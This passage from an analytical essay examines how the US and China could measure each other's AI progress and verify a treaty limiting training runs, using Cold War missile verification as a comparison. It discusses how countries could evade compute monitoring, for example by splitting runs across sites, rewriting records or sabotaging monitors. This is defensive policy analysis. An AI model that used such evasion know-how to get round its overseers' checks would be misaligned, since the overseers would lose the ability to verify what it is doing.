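Megawatts also become a poorer guide over time, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site had 237 megawatts of electrical power for computing in September 2026, equivalent to 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds, while compute would reach four and a half times its 2026 level. MIRVs similarly made counts of American silos a poorer guide to warhead numbers in the 1970s, because they let one missile carry several warheads.

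Better training methods have a similar effect and can't be seen in a photograph. According to Epoch AI, xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.6 × 10²⁴, roughly a hundredth as much, to train V3.1, released that August. On Epoch's index of ability, the two models scored 138.7 and 138.5. This is only one pair, and DeepSeek had six more months of other people's research to draw on. But anyone judging the two companies by their chips would have expected a much larger difference in ability.

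Chinese companies as a group have had far less compute than American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

### Chips made and sold

Analysts can also start from chip makers' sales. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and several publish their revenue. If one reports $30 billion in sales in a quarter and analysts believe that each chip brought in between $30,000 and $40,000, they can estimate that it sold between 750,000 and a million chips. This is better evidence than the Americans had for their missile forecast of 1957, because the chips have already been sold.

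Sales figures show how many chips exist, and satellite pictures help to show where some of them are. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 per cent.

Most of the missing compute is probably not secret, because Epoch's researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those they have covered are in the United States. But a government could not rule out hidden computing from these figures. Sales records also don't show where chips go after the first buyer. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips among the American sources of Chinese AI capability. A total for world sales may include those chips, but the total for China will be too low.

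### How far China is behind

A released model is the one part of a rival's programme that outsiders can test directly. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that, by this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

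The uncertainty in the scores is large compared with the gap. In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 152.0, and DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored 144.6. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the difference of 7.4 points is worth

7.4 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.3 months

Epoch's margins of error run from 148.8 to 157.2 for the American model and from 141.0 to 147.2 for the Chinese one. The gap is a little over one month between the nearest ends of those ranges and 14 months between the furthest. The true gap is probably well inside those extremes, but two careful analysts could read the same results and one could report three months and the other ten.

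Measurements of the gap between Chinese and American AI in 2026 disagree. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an analyst's commentary, put the gap at perhaps three to five months.

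Yet British and American government testers found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). For a government worried about military uses, that result matters more than the coding tests. The newest figure, one of the larger ones, comes from Ahmed, who reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). The reasons given include American controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one.

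Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives 6 per cent for June, a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek V3.2 was 4.9 per cent below GPT-5.2, which was equivalent to about six months. A gap of a few per cent is therefore not necessarily short in time, although Bloomberg's percentages come from different tests and cannot be converted into months this way.

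The lag is also a poor measure of what China could do alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate Chinese companies' own chips, talent and data from what they obtain from the United States through distillation, smuggling, espionage and other routes. They argue that what matters is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, they would slow down too, and a seven-month lag would be less threatening than it looks. If they mostly rely on their own work, they could catch up in about seven months.

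### Models that nobody has released

All these comparisons use release dates, and a company may finish a model long before releasing it. The real lead is the observed lead, plus the time the American company held its model back, minus the time the Chinese company held back its own. If the observed lead is seven months, the American delay four months and the Chinese delay one month, the real lead is ten months. If the American company never releases the model, outsiders have no release date to use in the calculation.

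That possibility became more realistic in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the debate inside the companies, where many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company could then use its best model for research while its public products gave rivals a false idea of its progress.

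During the Cold War, the Americans could detect a Soviet missile's test flights before it entered service, but an AI company can test a model entirely inside its own buildings. The best evidence about unreleased models has come from employees who talked to a reporter. Chinese officials can read that report, while American officials are unlikely to find anything as detailed about Chinese laboratories. American officials can treat the best released Chinese model as a minimum for China's capability, but they have no comparable way to set a maximum. That leaves room for the kind of worst-case estimate that produced the missile gap.

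### Between the silo and the vaccine plant

Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies on two properties, distinguishability and integration, which offer a way to judge how much AI resembles the weapons that states have managed to limit. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian. It depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors who examine a highly integrated technology are likely to learn secrets about many other things.

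| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | ICBMs since about 1970: satellites could check the limits | Warships and armoured vehicles: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s, cyber weapons and drones: almost no limits that anyone could verify |

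The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and ICBMs, which Vaynman and Volpe think helped to defeat the missile freeze proposed in 1964. By the early 1970s the ICBMs were in silos and the space rockets were not, so the problem had largely disappeared.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join biotechnology in the worst category, because any sign of military use will be hidden in software and so many weapons and products will rely on AI. This seems right for the models themselves. A model that finds weaknesses in a bank's network so the bank can repair them could also find weaknesses in an enemy's network.

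The hardware is a less clear case. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their comparison, so they did not test whether states could limit AI chips. They suspect that most of the technologies they left out would also be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But a data centre that draws 300 megawatts is much easier to find and measure than a biological laboratory. Distinguishability would also matter less under a limit on all large training runs, because observers would not need to determine whether a run was military. They would still have to tell training from other computing, which they cannot do from a photograph. Integration would remain a problem, because the same buildings may serve hospitals, banks and armies.

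AI is therefore harder to observe from outside than missile silos but easier than biotechnology. Outsiders can find many of the large sites and roughly measure their capacity, as they did with silos. But they can see what goes on inside no better than American satellites could tell a Soviet anthrax plant from a vaccine factory.

For technologies in the worst category, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to agree on behaviour instead of capabilities. A government might, for example, promise not to use AI to attack another country's power grid, which would be easier to verify than a limit on the models it owned. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after an attack.

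## What declarations and inspections of AI would have to do

Satellites can measure a data centre's cooling equipment, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. A government that wants to know has to get the information from its rival and then check it. The missile treaties suggest five things that such an arrangement would need:

- a unit that both sides can count, as they counted launchers and later warheads;
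- declarations that contrary evidence can prove false;
- checks that do not expose unrelated secrets;
- protection for the means of checking, like the 1972 promise not to interfere with satellites;
- warning early enough for the other side to respond.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a demanding test case in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation. Neither could carry out such a run unmonitored. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that showed any tampering, and a jointly run technical office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Both countries could go on building stronger models as long as they warned each other.

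### Counting chips and operations

Ideally, states would limit danger rather than computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers allowing a project only if an international body approved its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The paper sets this aside because AI safety is still too poorly understood, and uses the computation spent on pre-training, the long first stage of training, as a substitute.

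Chips are the closest equivalent of launchers. A declared number of chips sets a maximum on what a site can compute, much as START I's assigned numbers set a maximum on warheads. Suppose the treaty limit is 10²⁶ operations and a site has 10,000 H100 chips. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves at most about 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform

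10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵

operations. Inspectors who had counted the chips would know that this site alone could not finish a run above the limit in that time, and they would not need to look at its work. At a site with 20,000 chips they would.

A company could get around this by splitting one run between two sites of 10,000 chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, July 2025) that such splitting will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to check small data centres and the links between them. They might also have to deal with gaming chips, since the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

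The limit would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, the limit would have to fall to 5 × 10²⁵ after one year to catch the same models, and the site with 10,000 chips would no longer be below it. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when it answers a question. He still defends training computation as a warning sign for the near future, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that are hard to hide completely.

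### Records that can be proved false

A government can declare that its AI is safe with little risk of being proved wrong. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' own reports do not replace outside verification. Narrower claims are easier to test. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a blog post by people building verification tools, suggests declaring that certain chips are running one specific model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

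*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. A satellite image or an employee's report that revealed an undeclared data centre would prove the declaration false, just as a 49th silo would disprove a declaration of 48. An unauthorised run inside a declared data centre is harder to expose because the evidence is in the owner's computer records, which the owner could rewrite.

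A cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file, lets inspectors detect later changes to that file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If a laboratory hands over the string in March and the file in September, inspectors can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file has not changed. The file could already have been false in March, so inspectors also need to know that it is a true record of what the chips did.

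### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues propose to get those true records from monitored hardware, and to check them in a data centre that both sides trust. The scheme works as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the chips, network equipment and other hardware in a declared data centre. They then monitor it continuously so that nobody can alter it.
2. As the chips work, the hardware produces commitments to the data they use, including the code and the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
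3. The owner sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which the two sides have built together and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, then test whether the work followed the rules. The rival can contribute secret tests, so that the owner cannot prepare for them.
5. Both sides learn the result, but neither sees the other's data.

The commitments could come from the chips themselves or from devices that monitor their network traffic. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which can certify what code a chip ran while keeping the data private. The two sides could also enclose the hardware and install devices that record all network traffic in and out. Harack and colleagues think states could use both methods at once, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the system.

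They are less hopeful about adding new monitoring features to the chips themselves. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese inspector could not rule out that an American security feature was also a spying device. A separate monitor can be much simpler, and the two countries could make it together on an older production line, where it would be easier to check.

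The neutral data centre would not have to repeat everything. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a similar design based on network monitors, checks a random sample of the committed records. Under New START, each country had 18 inspections a year, but computers can check thousands of records. If 1 per cent of the records came from forbidden work and the centre checked 300 at random, its chance of finding at least one of them would be

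1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. This assumes that the test always recognises forbidden work. Like missile inspections, sampling covers only declared sites.

Harack and colleagues judged how ready the world was to verify different kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | If states had started in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Verifiable | Verifiable |
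| Share knowledge of AI risks | Verifiable, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Regulate computation in data centres | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | Not verifiable | Perhaps |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The scheme therefore did not exist in working form in July 2025. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might produce the separate monitors within several months of focused work, but they listed many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale. They also wanted more research on whether confidential computing could withstand the most sophisticated cyberattacks, and a realistic plan for the neutral data centre. Their forecast of success within a few years depends on governments making a serious effort, but they based it on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including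 rapid progress in training methods and heavy military use of AI.

Governments could start with an incomplete system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends accepting known gaps at first, with the legal authority in place to close them quickly once political leaders want to.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what the two countries could check together. It turns the goals of AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary ways of verifying them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The paper describes these mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

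The labels correspond roughly to methods in other proposals. Oversight relies on people and institutions, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who report violations. Harack and colleagues think states could set up these checks comparatively quickly, but that the checks are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

Proof relies on mathematics. In an example from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the program, data and result are genuine while seeing only the result. This would be ideal for rivals, but proving facts about a large AI system this way is still difficult. The design based on network monitors would use such proofs only if they mature.

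The infrastructure approach relies on physical equipment, including chips, network monitors and secure buildings. It most resembles the fence and scales at Votkinsk. The Oxford scheme combines all three approaches. Monitors produce the commitments, cryptography protects the data, and people inspect the hardware. This is sensible because a mathematical proof about one computer's records cannot rule out a second computer in the next room.

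### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's main requirement, which he calls "filterability", is that inspectors should be able to learn whether a country is complying without learning anything else. The inspected country should also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to trust inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see.

Inspecting AI chips poses Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off in a difficult form, because the same chips may serve a laboratory, a bank and an intelligence agency. A monitor that reported only "no run above the limit" each week would disclose little, but one that reported hours of use could show when a laboratory started a new experiment. A rival could combine those hours with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out when the next model was due. It could also store the data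 and analyse them years later with better AI.

Daley argues that these problems feed one another:

1. A country fears what its rival could infer from the records, so it restricts them.
2. With fewer records, the rival becomes less certain that the country is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use the doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof.
4. The stricter standard requires more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

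Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because if improved AI can extract more information from the same records, the inspected country has reason to hand over fewer of them.

In the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban, the Americans wanted inspections because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviets feared that inspections would be a cover for spying. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from seismology. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests.

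The inspections at Votkinsk showed that the loop is not inevitable. But disclosing a missile's length without its secrets is much easier than disclosing a training run's size without the rest of a laboratory's work. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he cautions that nobody has shown the same for a whole treaty facing a hostile state.

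Some remedies do not require new cryptography. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would expose less. Daley wants the two sides to agree in advance which methods of cheating to test, and then have independent teams try them. Critics who demanded more access would then have to point to a test result instead of just imagining another way to cheat.

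### Protecting the means of checking

A country could defeat any of these systems by disabling it. The 1972 rule protected satellites, and an AI treaty would probably have to protect monitors, network links and the neutral data centre as well. It would also need a rule against hiding a data centre's power and cooling equipment to mislead observers.

Such a rule could cause the same kind of dispute as the shelters over the Minuteman silos did. Data centre owners have legitimate reasons to enclose noisy equipment and to encrypt their customers' data, so a treaty could not simply forbid either. It would have to specify which records must be readable, as START I did for most missile telemetry.

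A failed monitor would be harder to interpret than a destroyed satellite. It might have broken down, the owner might have sabotaged it, or a third country might have attacked it to cause a quarrel. Harack and colleagues note that states often cannot identify who is behind a cyberattack. The two sides would therefore need a private forum for discussing ambiguous failures, like the Standing Consultative Commission for missiles. They could also agree that a site must stop work until its monitor is running again, which would remove most of the benefit of breaking one.

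Employees are another source of evidence, because they can confirm or contradict what their employers declare. The United Nations document therefore includes whistleblower protection among its verification methods. Employees' accounts could matter a great deal for unreleased models. Neither government seems likely to extend this protection to people in its military programmes.

### An agreement with a clock

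Declarations and inspections would have to reveal a forbidden training run before it finished. A government can easily copy a finished model, unlike a missile, so even with perfect records, a rival that learned of the run afterwards would be too late to prevent the result.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a country would have to respond if the other side cheated. In its scenario, two countries agree to stop improving their best AI models for 36 months, but both continue safety research and keep acquiring chips. A country that starts cheating in the second year therefore has more computing power than one that starts in the first month, and needs less time to gain an advantage. The time available to respond shrinks even though neither country's AI models have changed.

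Gan scores four possible outcomes for each country: 2.5 for a pause that both respect, 3.2 for secretly pulling ahead, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If monitors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the open race.

Let w be the number of months in which a response would still help, and let m be the rate at which monitoring detects a cheater, in expected findings per month. The cheater escapes detection for the whole period with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

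3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With less time, the countries need more monitoring.

But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will join unless what remains is worth at least as much as a race:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0

so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, which is about 6.9 months.

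| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the time a cheater would need to catch up falls to 6.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. Doubling the cost of monitoring prevents the agreement from starting. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so halving the cost preserves almost the entire agreement.

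| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The countries start with equal capability and compute, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
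| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

These dates are not forecasts. They depend on several assumptions:

- One country is six months behind but would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas.
- Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause.
- The time available to answer a cheating leader stays at 12 months.
- A country can restart its programme immediately, and the monitors never raise a false alarm.
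- Falling behind even temporarily counts as losing, although in the model the original leader would still reach the final stage of AI development first.
- Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, without evidence to set them.

The shrinking response time is a more robust result than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth in compute and appears in every version of the example in which a response is possible. A treaty that restricted new chips as well as training runs would make the response time shrink more slowly.

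Gan's standard of deterrence is also fairly weak. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that meets it would catch only 32 per cent of cheaters in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government might not want to rely on it. Catching 80 per cent in time would take 0.134 findings per month, more than twice what either country is willing to pay for.

Gan's monitoring cost of 27 covers money and effort but not the secrets that monitoring might expose. By the same formulas, no agreement can start if the cost exceeds 47, so one would be ruled out if governments valued the lost secrecy at three-quarters of the original cost. Daley's demand for separable signals is therefore partly about reducing the total cost of monitoring.

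The model is directly relevant to Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. They would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips, and train only in audited data centres. Five years is much longer than the pause in Gan's example, so the plan would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in compute.

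### Why a leader might refuse

The main objection is that a country expecting to win has little reason to let its rival watch. If a large enough lead in AI brings lasting dominance, early warning helps the country behind at the leader's expense. Daley accepts this and presents his proposal as useful only if neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. He also says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

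One reply is that a country may be wrong about whether it is ahead, as the Americans were during the missile gap. A leading country that gives its rivals warning of its progress also gets warning of theirs. Emery-Xu and colleagues' case for openness partly supports this reply, but it fails when a small lead is highly decisive, which is the situation a confident leader believes it is in.

A stronger reply is that winning might not be worth much if the race ends in disaster. In Gan's example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, 0.9 of it from the lower risk. The pause also keeps the leader's advantage at its current size.

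This reply works only if both governments believe in the danger. If the risk were 10 per cent whatever they did, Gan's formulas would require a response time of about 49 months, four times what is available at the start. A single government that held this view could prevent an agreement. Better inspections would not change its mind, though evidence about the danger might.

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. Verification could address that concern. However, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against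 "dangerous" Chinese models. Inspections would do little to reassure someone who believes safety depends on keeping that lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began with talks on AI, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

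Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again by or in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as President Trump prefers.

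*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define "incident". In earlier talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

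Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not explain what these were. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work.

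The September texts do not provide for verification. They do not require either country to declare its chips or training runs, keep records for the other or admit inspectors. Each country would choose what to report through the incident channel. Unlike a missing New START notification, an unreported AI incident would not break any published rule or contradict any earlier declaration. The military pledge is also the kind that Harack and colleagues considered hardest to verify, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person or a program made a decision inside a weapon or a command post.

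The channel could still be useful. A prompt explanation might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The two countries also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Their experts could use these exchanges to try out monitoring equipment before anyone negotiates a treaty. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments agreed to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
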